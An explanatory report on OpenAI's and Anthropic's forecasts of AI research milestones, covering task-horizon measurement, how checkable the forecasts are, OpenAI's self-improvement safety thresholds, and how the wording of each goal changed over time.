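# What AI developers mean by "research intern," "automated researcher" and "powerful AI," and whether the forecasts can be checked

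## The milestones at a glance and what makes a forecast checkable

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have forecast when those systems will do scientific research. In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave dates of September 2026 for a "research intern" and 2028 for an automated AI researcher (Bellan, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, 2025). In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it has met the first goal and gives March 2028 as the date for the second. Its competitor Anthropic announced in March 2025, alongside recommendations to the US government, that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic defines the term by a list of properties, including the intellect of a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines. Google DeepMind has set no dated research milestone, but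 its leaders offer estimates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

These forecasts sound alike, but they concern different things, and it is not obvious what evidence would prove any of them right or wrong.

### Agents, AI R&D and recursive self-improvement

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, without a person prompting each step. For example, an agent asked to fix a broken program can read the code, change it, run it, look at the error and try again, whereas a simple chatbot answers a question and stops.

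AI R&D is the research and engineering involved in building and improving AI systems. Much of it is slow, repetitive work. Transformer's article *When AI starts writing itself* describes people adjusting training settings, running thousands of tests and looking for ways to get more out of the same hardware. OpenAI uses a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI that sorts the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. A system can be very good at building code and datasets but of little use for deciding what to work on, so "AI does AI research" can mean quite different things.

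Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. If each generation speeds up development of the next, progress could compound. Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research, whom Transformer interviewed, imagines a company running thousands or millions of copies of a system that matches a top human scientist. He thinks a shortage of computing power is the strongest reason to expect this process to stall early.

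### The task horizon

People who follow AI progress often cite a system's task horizon, which is the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on METR's site explains the method.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times or, for some tasks, an expert's estimate. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Agents fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The 50% horizon is the task length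 at which the curve crosses 50%.

In symbols, let *t* be the time a person needs for a task, *h* the 50% horizon, and *β* a number for how steeply success falls off. The predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

If an agent has a horizon of four hours and a *β* of 1, the formula gives it a 50% chance on a four-hour task, 80% on a one-hour task and 20% on a sixteen-hour task. These two numbers determine the whole curve, so METR (2026), in a post on the method's limits, cautions that the 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% one.

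The four hours in this example are how long the task takes a person. The agent might finish in one hour, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% is an average across tasks, and the success rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

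Three features of the method limit what a horizon can show about research. The person in the comparison is more like a new hire than an experienced member of the team, because METR's tasks require no knowledge of an existing project. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can score, and agents do worse on messier work. Finally, the estimates are imprecise. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and 16 hours is less than the "few days" of skilled work in OpenAI's description of a research intern.

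### Running time, direction and speed

Discussions of automated research tend to conflate how long a system works, how much a person directs it, and how much it speeds up research. A task horizon measures a fourth thing, how hard a task the system can manage.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether a change to the training data improves a small model. In January the agent tries three versions of the change in two hours, and the researcher corrects it twice. By June a newer agent tries thirty versions in twenty hours, again with two corrections. It runs ten times as long with the same amount of human direction, but the research may be hardly any faster. If the team must still wait three weeks for enough computer chips to test the best version at full size, the answer arrives at about the same time as before. An agent can also become more useful while its running time falls, for example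 by doing January's two-hour job in ten minutes.

OpenAI's report gives separate evidence on running time, direction and speed. For running time, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an agent running) for every workday of human labour by mid-August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. For direction, OpenAI counted interventions, the points at which a person corrects or redirects an agent. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one. The evidence on speed was vaguer: OpenAI's staff had the impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but the company expected the overall pace to lag behind its counts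 of code and experiments.

That lag arises because coding is only part of a project. If writing code takes 40 days of a 100-day project and agents make that ten times faster, the project still takes 64 days, a speedup of about 1.6. Sixty of those days are work that the agents have not sped up.

Fewer interventions do not necessarily mean less human work either. METR expects that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take longer to deal with. For example, five corrections of fifteen minutes take a researcher 75 minutes, more than the 50 minutes needed for ten corrections of five minutes. To estimate a research speedup from a task horizon, somebody would have to record how long people spend prompting the agent, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. This requires much richer data, such as screen recordings,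 than a benchmark provides.

### The clairvoyance test

Forecasters have an old test for whether a question is clear enough to have an answer. Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, called it the clarity test; many forecasters now call it the clairvoyance test. The test involves an imaginary clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper, log file and instrument, but who has no judgement and will not guess at what anyone meant. A question passes if the clairvoyant can answer yes or no without asking what the words mean.

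*'Operationalizable' questions*, a guide to posing research questions, gives the example of whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual ranking of economies before 2050, which is more or less checkable. It also gives the example of whether an AI will show a goal that its makers did not give it, which is not checkable because nobody has settled how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. Forecasts about "AGI" have a similar problem, and *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for forecasters, gives "AGI" as its first example of an ambiguous term.

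The test is hard for AI milestones because the clairvoyant cannot exercise judgement. OpenAI describes its research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. A clairvoyant could list every task that OpenAI's agents attempted in September 2026, with the running time, the result and each time a researcher stepped in. But to say whether the system "can carry out" such tasks, they would have to ask how many of them, and how often. More data would not help, because someone still has to decide where to set the threshold.

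Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has run large forecasting competitions, argues that such vagueness protects forecasters from being proved wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues note in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. They add that forecasters whose predictions have not come true can say that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Forecasters can do all this without being dishonest. In *Edge Master Class 2015* (2015), Tetlock calls vagueness a survival skill for well-known pundits, who sound as if they are taking a risk but leave out the conditions, the time frame or the likelihood. This is a rational way to keep their credibility when the world is full of surprises.

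OpenAI and Anthropic do better than Tetlock's pundits by naming dates. But a date doesn't make a forecast checkable if the event is vaguely defined or the forecast says only that it could happen. In its announcement, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In the submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". If 2027 ends with no such system, the first forecast will have failed but the second will not, because "could" allows for any outcome and "as soon as" sets an earliest date but no latest one.

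Giving a probability with the forecast would help, though one event can't show whether the probability was a good one. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* describes a journalist who called a forecast wrong after it had put a 25% chance on a law being upheld, even though things with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time. Competitions deal with this by scoring many forecasts together, usually with the Brier score. This is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 75% scores 0.06 if the event happens and 0.56 if it doesn't. The competition that Tetlock's team won, which the US intelligence community sponsored, averaged such scores over more than 200 questions. The AI companies have offered only a handful of milestones, far too few to grade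 anyone as a forecaster, but people can reasonably hope to check whether each event happened.

In another session of the same class, Tetlock described a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because the questions that resolve cleanly tend to be about smaller things than the ones policymakers care about. A forecast that a named model will reach a certain score on a certain test by a certain day would easily pass the clairvoyance test, but readers would learn little from it about whether AI can do research.

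### Six questions to ask of a milestone

Suppose someone forecasts that "AI will do the work of a researcher by 2028." The clairvoyant would need to ask that person six questions before answering.

1. Which system? It could be a product on sale or a model that only the company's staff can use, and one agent or hundreds working together. The software around a model matters as well. METR chooses and adjusts the program that gives each model its tools before it measures anything.

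2. Which tasks? Ability varies enormously from one kind of work to another. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. "The work of a researcher" might mean debugging an experiment or choosing which experiment is worth a month of computing.

3. How much human help? METR itself runs into this one. If a system had a three-year horizon, would it match a person who gets a manager's usual feedback for three years, or one who works entirely alone? METR's answer is that there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involves going back and forth with a human.

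4. What success rate? The imaginary agent with the four-hour horizon manages one-hour tasks 80% of the time. If its curve held that far out, it would reach 98% only on tasks of about five minutes. METR considers 98% or more necessary for some work, where errors are costly or hard to spot, before automating it is worthwhile, and it does not think current benchmarks can measure reliability of 99% at all.

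5. What date? "By 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. It also leaves open whether one success in a demonstration would count, or whether the system must be doing the work routinely by then.

6. Who judges? Forecasting sites such as Metaculus require resolution criteria, rules written in advance that, in the words of Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, "spell out how and when a question will resolve". Even careful people leave gaps. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, recounts a bet from 2016 about restaurants selling dishes of cultured meat for less than $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear what "regularly sell" meant, or what counted as a restaurant, and the dispute went to an arbiter. OpenAI's research intern has had no arbiter: the company set the goal, chose the measurements and announced the result, having met the target, as Fortune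 (2026) put it, "according to its own metrics".

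## OpenAI: the research intern and the automated researcher, as first stated and as later defined

OpenAI (2025) set out both milestones in a livestream on 28 October, the day it presented a new corporate structure. Altman opened by promising to be unusually open about the company's internal research goals, because he thought the public had an interest in knowing them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, then explained the goals and gave their dates. OpenAI has since reworded both goals several times, so whether it has met the first one depends partly on which wording is used.

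### A dated goal instead of a definition of AGI

OpenAI's mission is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, but Altman argued that a research goal with a date is more useful than a definition of AGI. He recalled that people at the company once pictured AGI as an "oracular thing in the sky", whereas they now wanted to make tools for other people to use. Pachocki thought the term might understate what was coming. He thought AI systems "smarter than all of us on a large number of critical axes" might be less than a decade away.

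Altman's argument is reasonable. Two people who disagree about whether a system is generally intelligent could still agree that it had run an experiment correctly, and with a date, everyone knows when to check. But "researcher" is also vague, since it covers both a student who runs someone else's experiments and a professor who decides what a laboratory will study for the next ten years. Replacing AGI with a researcher as the goal helps only if OpenAI explains which kind of researcher it means, and neither speaker gave much detail when announcing the goals.

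Both speakers warned that the dates could be wrong. Pachocki said that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them" and described them as the dates OpenAI plans around. Altman said, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before", and called the two milestones "plausible". These warnings would have been a fair defense if OpenAI had missed the first date.

Altman described the forecast more firmly once the date had passed. In his keynote at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, on 29 September 2026, he said the company had predicted a year earlier that it would reach the goal within 12 months (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). In 2025, he had called the goal plausible without saying how likely it was.

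OpenAI also had a commercial reason to present ambitious goals, though this doesn't mean the goals were insincere. In the livestream, Altman put the company's commitments to data centres and related infrastructure at about $1.4 trillion over many years, and said OpenAI would need much more if Pachocki's research worked out as they expected.

### The research intern, October 2025 to September 2026

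Pachocki described the first milestone as "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a lot of computing power. Altman called it "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant". He added in a post on X that the intern would be "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the specialised chips AI companies use to train and run models. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) repeated the phrase six months before the deadline.

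To meet the October wording, the interns would have to make OpenAI's researchers faster, but Pachocki did not say by how much. A 10% speedup might count as meaningful, or OpenAI might have had a doubling in mind. He also did not list any tasks or set a limit on how much help the interns could have.

Pachocki suggested thinking about progress in general in terms of how long people would need for the tasks that models can do. He put the models of the time at about five hours, citing their results in contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school students. This is a looser use of the task horizon than METR's, whose estimate for GPT-5 was less than half as long. Contest problems also have clear answers, unlike many research problems.

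Pachocki gave a task length for the intern in a March 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) quotes him as wanting a system that people could delegate tasks to "that would take a person a few days". If "a few days" means three eight-hour days, that would be 24 hours of work, about five times the figure from October.

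In the same article, Heaven writes that OpenAI is planning "an autonomous AI research intern" by September. Heaven puts the phrase in quotation marks, which suggests that it came from OpenAI, and explains that such an intern would handle a few specific research problems without help. "Autonomous" went further than Pachocki's description of the intern in October, when he used "autonomously" only for the 2028 researcher.

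Pachocki was more cautious when he talked about his own use of AI. The Decoder, a technology news site, highlighted a passage from the interview in which he said he could hand over experiments that used to take him a week to code and have them back after a weekend. But he would not let the AI "take the reins and design the whole thing".

Pachocki made a similar distinction in April in a podcast interview, Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026). When the host asked how OpenAI would know that it had an intern, and what sort of workflow would show it, he said the intern differed from the full researcher in "the span of time that we would have it work mostly autonomously" and "the specificity of the task that has to be given".

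He expected a system that could take a particular idea for improving a model, or for running an evaluation differently, and carry it out. He thought "we have the pieces that we mostly just need to put together" for that. But he said "not this year" about anyone being able to tell a system to improve a model's abilities, or to "go solve alignment" (the problem of getting AI to act as people intend), and have it do so.

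For example, a researcher might suspect that a model writes poor proofs because its training data contains too few long ones. Under Pachocki's distinction, the researcher could ask an intern to test this idea. Finding out why the model writes poor proofs, with no idea to start from, would be closer to the full researcher's job.

Pachocki pointed out later in the conversation that the two differences are connected. Even when a maths problem is fully specified, someone who needs a year to solve it faces an open-ended question about what to do on the first day. A system that works for longer therefore has to make more of its own decisions, so limiting the intern's tasks to "a few days" also limits how much judgement it needs.

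Pachocki did not quite answer the host's question, because he distinguished between two kinds of system without giving a test for either. As signs that the plan was on track, he mentioned that OpenAI now used Codex, its coding agent, for most of its programming, and that its models had made progress in mathematics and physics. He expected "a pretty continual evolution" from Codex towards longer and more independent work. If the intern develops gradually from a coding tool, OpenAI would have to choose a threshold for saying it has arrived, because there would be no obvious date.

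OpenAI defined "research intern" on 6 September 2026, in the same post in which it said it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It described the intern as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Parts of this definition were already months old.

The latest restatement appears to have come at DevDay, where Altman said, "We now have an AI research intern". Constantin reports that Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, then said the company's models were completing more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. That figure does not match the September definition, which allows longer tasks and human help. A system could easily do well on one standard and badly on the other.

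### Did OpenAI narrow the intern goal?

A sceptic could say that OpenAI lowered the goal to match what it had built. In October the interns had to accelerate researchers, but the September definition left out both acceleration and the hundreds of thousands of GPUs. OpenAI described the intern as "autonomous" in March and as working "under human direction" in September. The word "including" also makes the standard easier to meet, because OpenAI does not specify how many of the intern's tasks must take a few days.

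eWeek's description of the result supports this reading. It compares the intern to "a parallel execution layer around human researchers", in which people decide what needs doing and agents take on bounded pieces of it. This matches the September definition well but is some way from an autonomous intern.

The other reading is that OpenAI started with a loose goal and made it specific. Interns normally work under supervision, and Altman had called the system an assistant from the start. Saying that it accelerates "our researchers" also implies that OpenAI would still have researchers. The dates support this reading too. The "few days" standard was public by 20 March, more than five months before OpenAI announced success, and Pachocki had ruled out open-ended tasks by 9 April. At that point OpenAI's agents were still running for fewer hours in total than its researchers were working, and the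 company could only guess how good its models would be by August.

The second reading fits most of the evidence better. The September definition largely combines the task length from March with the limit on open-ended work from April, and anyone who followed Pachocki's interviews could have put it together before the summer. But OpenAI had not written it down as a definition. Doing so would have been simple and would have removed much of the suspicion.

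Even so, dropping "accelerate" is a real change, because agents can complete long tasks without speeding up research much. OpenAI reported that its staff felt they were moving faster, so it may have met the October standard too, but its later definition no longer required it to show that research had sped up.

In another respect the goal became harder. A coding assistant that saved every researcher an hour a day might have satisfied the October wording without ever completing a task longer than a few minutes, but it would not satisfy the September wording. The two wordings measure different things, so a fair assessment of the intern would use both.

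### The automated researcher

OpenAI has changed its description of the 2028 milestone more than its description of the intern. In October 2025, Pachocki spoke of a system capable of "autonomously delivering on larger research projects" and of a "fully automated AI researcher". Altman called it "like a legitimate AI researcher". Neither mentioned supervision when giving the date.

In March 2026, Pachocki told Heaven that OpenAI was getting close to models "capable of working indefinitely in a coherent way just like people do". He expected eventually to have "a whole research lab in a data center", but he wanted "people in charge and setting the goals", even if AI did all the work in the lab.

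OpenAI gave people a larger role in a plan it published in June. The plan described a system that would "increasingly automate the research process itself" while staying "steerable, accountable, and connected to people". The company believed that by March 2028 it "may have a significant fraction of our research" done by AI "in tandem with our own researchers". This was a belief about OpenAI's own research, not a definition of the automated researcher, but it is much weaker than the October wording. If AI systems did a third of OpenAI's research in March 2028 and people did the rest, the June expectation would be met, but the research would not be fully automated.

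By 6 September, OpenAI was aiming for a researcher that "can work under human supervision" to make progress on deep learning (the technique behind current AI systems) and on alignment. It kept the March 2028 date and the word "automated", but in that post it did not repeat "fully" or "autonomously" when describing the researcher.

Pachocki explained some of the thinking behind this in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay that OpenAI published the same day. The essay lists three "north stars" for the company. The first combines building an automated researcher with "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". Pachocki sees keeping people involved as the core challenge in automating AI research, more than achieving the automation itself.

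Internal results had led him to strongly expect that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He worried that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, and he did not think the field should greatly accelerate AI research in the short term.

This suggests that OpenAI may still expect to be able to build a researcher that can work alone, but may have changed the wording because it decided that the system should be supervised. But "can work under human supervision" would also describe a system that needs supervision because it makes too many mistakes. Such a system would fall short of the October 2025 goal, whereas one that could work alone but was not allowed to might meet it. An outsider who saw people supervising the researcher in March 2028 could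 not tell which kind it was. OpenAI could show which it was by reporting how well the system does on some projects when nobody steps in.

Heaven also describes a researcher that could work on mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, and business and policy problems, while OpenAI's September wording covers only deep learning and alignment. OpenAI probably hasn't narrowed its goal, since Pachocki introduced both milestones in 2025 by asking how automation would affect OpenAI's own work. In *An Alien Mind*, he adds that OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but gives priority to self-improvement and alignment research. An AI could therefore meet the 2028 goal without being much use in other fields, such as biology.

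Some of the more dramatic versions of the milestones come from journalists. AI Productivity wrote that Altman had promised a system that would make small scientific discoveries by September 2026, but when Altman and Pachocki gave that date for the intern, neither said it would make discoveries. OpenAI has a separate forecast about discoveries. Reports in The Decoder, MIT Technology Review and Fortune also went further than OpenAI's own statements, as the table shows.

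| Milestone and date of wording | OpenAI's words | Journalist's paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Intern, October 2025 | "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" | "significantly accelerate human scientific research" (The Decoder) |
| Researcher, March 2026 | "people in charge and setting the goals" | "tackle large, complex problems by itself" (Heaven) |
| Researcher, September 2026 | "can work under human supervision" | "could set its own research questions" (Fortune) |

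The Decoder's paraphrase turns a goal for one company's staff into a goal for science as a whole. Fortune's matters most because it adds the ability to choose research questions, one of the hardest parts of a researcher's job. OpenAI did not promise that in its announcement. It said that people at the company still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and it left open whether that would change by 2028.

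### The "High" and "Critical" levels for self-improvement

Six months before the livestream, OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), already described AI systems that do AI research. The policy covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The current text, version 2, dates from 15 April 2025. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", and reaching either one triggers extra safeguards.

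A model reaches the High level for self-improvement if its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer ...". OpenAI measures this against "those researchers' 2024 baseline", so tools they have gained since then do not make the level harder to reach. A model at this level requires tighter security, such as better protection against theft. OpenAI regards High as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and thinks it should have made significant progress on larger safety investments by then.

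On 3 September 2026, three days before the intern announcement, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), concludes that on self-improvement "Astra does not reach our High threshold". OpenAI was therefore saying that week that it had a research intern, but nothing equivalent to giving every researcher a mid-career engineer.

These two statements are consistent, since an intern is more junior than a mid-career engineer, but the line between the two levels is unclear. A mid-career engineer would presumably also spend much of the time on well-defined tasks that take a few days, which OpenAI says its intern can do. The engineer might be more reliable, need less direction or help more of the staff, but the definitions don't specify which of these differences matters.

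The original wording would have made the intern easier to compare with the High level. "Meaningfully accelerate our researchers" and High both describe an effect on OpenAI's staff, so the intern would have required a smaller effect of the same kind. The September definition concerns tasks instead. A model could meet it by completing enough tasks and still be far from High because only a few teams had found a use for it.

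To judge whether Astra had reached High, OpenAI ran five sets of tests.

- The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation contains 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI says this is a meaningful improvement on its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol but below its indicative threshold for High.
- KernelGen 1P asks the model to write fast, correct low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware. OpenAI says that Astra performs strongly.
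- NanoGPT gives the model one chip and asks it to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The score is the share of the original training time that the model saves. The best human solution saves 72.38%, so it takes a little over a quarter of the original time.
- PostTrainBench Lite gives the model one chip and five hours to improve a small open-source model on a particular benchmark. It scores 0 if the small model gets no better and 1 if it catches up with a reference version that has already had this kind of training.
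- MLE-Bench Revised consists of 72 problems of the kind found in machine-learning competitions, such as training a model to make predictions from a set of data.

The debugging test is the closest to an intern's work. Its bugs came from real projects, and the time researchers took to fix them overlaps with the "few days" in the September definition. Astra's score shows that it can do many such tasks but fails on about one in five. OpenAI concludes from the result that research debugging is "not fully solved".

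All five tests have a clear target and a score, so they measure how well a model does on well-defined tasks. The High level depends on how much difference the model makes to every researcher at the company. A model might fix four bugs out of five and make little difference if researchers spend most of their time on other things. It might also make a large difference while failing many of the tests. To judge whether a model is High, OpenAI therefore has to infer its effect on researchers from its test scores. The company is careful about this inference in places. For example, it notes that doing well on NanoGPT does not show that Astra could design and run one of the company's largest training runs.

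The finding applies to GPT-6 Astra as it stood in early September. OpenAI has launched other models since then, including GPT-6.1 Sol at DevDay.

The Critical level is much closer to the automated researcher. It applies to a model "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)", which OpenAI would recognise by either of two signs. The early sign is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The later sign is a model producing "a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from the o1 model to o3. It suggests that four weeks would be fast enough, which implies that such a step took about 20 weeks in 2024.

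If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In October 2025, OpenAI set its 2028 goal of a "fully automated AI researcher", even though six months earlier it had listed "fully automated AI R&D" as a reason to halt development. A fully automated researcher would not necessarily be superhuman or make progress five times faster. But OpenAI could run a very large number of copies at once, so it would be risky to assume that the company could reach the goal and remain below Critical.

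A researcher that works under human supervision, alongside OpenAI's staff, is further from that level. The newer wording therefore fits the company's safety policy better than the original did. OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason for the change in either of its 6 September posts, though it says there that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, which provides some evidence of how OpenAI responds when a model does. On 7 August, after preliminary signs that Astra might be at that level, OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power used to train models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, though most of the freed capacity went to other models. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after imposing the restrictions. A Critical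 finding on self-improvement might take longer to resolve, because the danger there is that AI development outpaces people's ability to oversee it.

It may also be difficult to tell when a model has reached that level. The May 2026 post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the policy has no working definition of a generational improvement, no way to compare progress between releases and no figure for "several months". This is a serious objection by OpenAI's own standards, because being measurable is one of the five conditions an area must meet before the company tracks it. The post also questions whether OpenAI should certify the result itself.

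The post also objects that the later sign would come too late. If AI development ran at five times its 2024 pace for seven months, it would produce 35 months' worth of progress before anyone could say the pace had been sustained. The post contrasts this with Anthropic, which used a threshold of two times. OpenAI might answer that the early sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", exists to catch the problem sooner, but it is no easier to measure than "generational improvement".

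As a replacement, the post proposes that OpenAI should halt when a model's 50% task horizon on METR's measure passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. Outsiders could check that number, at least in principle. But METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and two months is more than 300 working hours, roughly 20 times as long. Someone would have to build a much longer set of tasks, and pay people to complete them, before the proposed limit could be useful.

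## Anthropic: powerful AI as a list of properties

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replaced AGI with a list of six properties, whereas OpenAI replaced it with two job titles. He published the list in an October 2024 essay about the good that AI could do. The system it describes is far more capable than OpenAI's research intern, and most of the list has little to do with AI research.

Anthropic and its leaders have also made more direct statements about AI doing research. Jack Clark, a co-founder, has estimated the probability that AI will build its own successor. The company's safety policy sets thresholds for AI R&D, and Amodei once forecast how much code AI would write. These statements concern different events, so Anthropic could be right about one and wrong about another.

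### The six properties

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, wanted to describe what might happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, so he had to say what would start the clock. He had in mind a model similar in form to today's language models, or perhaps several models working together, with these properties:

1. Intellect. The model is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.

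2. Interfaces. It can use text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, like a person working remotely. It can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, all with more skill than "the most capable humans in the world".

3. Independent work. People can give it tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and it does them "in the way a smart employee would, asking for clarification as necessary".

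4. Physical reach. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.

5. Copies and speed. The computing resources used to train it can run millions of copies. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

6. Cooperation. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people would, perhaps with some of them specially trained for particular jobs.

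Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The second property may be harder to satisfy than the first, the comparison with Nobel Prize winners. It covers everything a person can do through a computer, including routine tasks like navigating a supplier's website, and requires the model to beat the best people at all of them. METR found that agents have much shorter task horizons when they operate a computer by sight, which suggests that a model could satisfy the first property well before the second.

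The fifth property depends partly on hardware. Amodei says in a footnote that AI systems already worked at about the right speed in 2024, when they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. The number of copies depends on how many chips the developer has, and he expected the largest clusters to be big enough by about 2027. Two companies could therefore train equally clever models, but only the one with the larger data centre would have powerful AI.

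A million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in a day as ten million people, but not necessarily as much science. An experiment that requires cells to grow for three weeks would still take three weeks, and Amodei expects delays like this to hold back even a country of geniuses at first.

Amodei's main example of a researcher was a biologist. He imagined AI designing experiments and running them with laboratory robots, or telling people which ones to run, as the head of a laboratory does with graduate students. OpenAI's automated researcher, by contrast, only has to make progress on deep learning and alignment. Amodei thought powerful AI would probably help build even more powerful AI, but he expected this to matter less than readers might imagine, because things other than intelligence would limit progress.

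### Why Amodei avoids "AGI"

Amodei thinks the term "AGI" is imprecise and too closely associated with hype and science fiction. He prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering".

In a passage Schacht quotes on a personal blog, Amodei also objects that AGI is a meaningless buzzword if it means "some discrete thing". He is happy to say he believes in AGI if it means that AI keeps getting better until it is smarter than people, and then continues improving. Schacht points out that Amodei then describes a country of geniuses, which is one of the best descriptions of an almost discrete point that Schacht has read.

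Amodei can consistently hold that AI progress is smooth and that it is useful to mark a threshold along the way, as people do when they say that a child becomes an adult at 18. But his definition of powerful AI lists six properties, and AI could acquire them years apart. If powerful AI requires all six, it arrives only when AI acquires the last one. A forecaster who is thinking mainly about intellect would probably name a date that is too early.

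### How the date and the wording changed

In an October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. He then set timing aside, since the essay was about what would happen after powerful AI arrived.

Anthropic changed the properties, the forecast date and its stated confidence in its March 2025 recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The submission lists four properties instead of six, leaving out the model's copies, their speed and their ability to cooperate. It also lowers the standard for some of the others. The model has to match Nobel Prize winners rather than be smarter than them, and it has to be able to use a computer, but not better than anyone alive. The submission keeps the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", although the listed properties no longer require more than one copy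 of the model.

The accompanying announcement was worded more firmly. In it, Anthropic introduces its expectation of late 2026 or early 2027 with "As our CEO Dario Amodei writes", but Amodei's essay gave 2026 only as an early possibility. Elsewhere, the submission states without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated the original six properties almost word for word, so the shorter list did not replace them. He wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. He saw a "decent chance" that it would take only one to two years and a "very strong chance" that it would come in the next few years. He had also become more confident that AI would surpass people across the board.

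His main reason was the scaling laws, the observation that AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks. He also thought AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on the next generation of models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) made his view sound firmer, describing a "strong belief" that the country of geniuses would arrive within a year or two.

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said he was about 90% confident of a country of geniuses within ten years. He also had a hunch, which he put at around 50/50, that it would take one to three years. By June he had made the forecast conditional. *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold "for only a year or two longer".

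The table converts these statements into calendar dates.

| Statement | Properties | When | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, October 2024 | Six | 2026 at the earliest | "could"; perhaps much later |
| Submission, March 2025 | Four | Late 2026 or 2027 at the earliest | "could" |
| Announcement, March 2025 | Four | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "we expect" |
| Essay, January 2026 | Six | Early 2027 to early 2028 | "decent chance" |
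| Interview, February 2026 | Country of geniuses | Early 2027 to early 2029 | About even |
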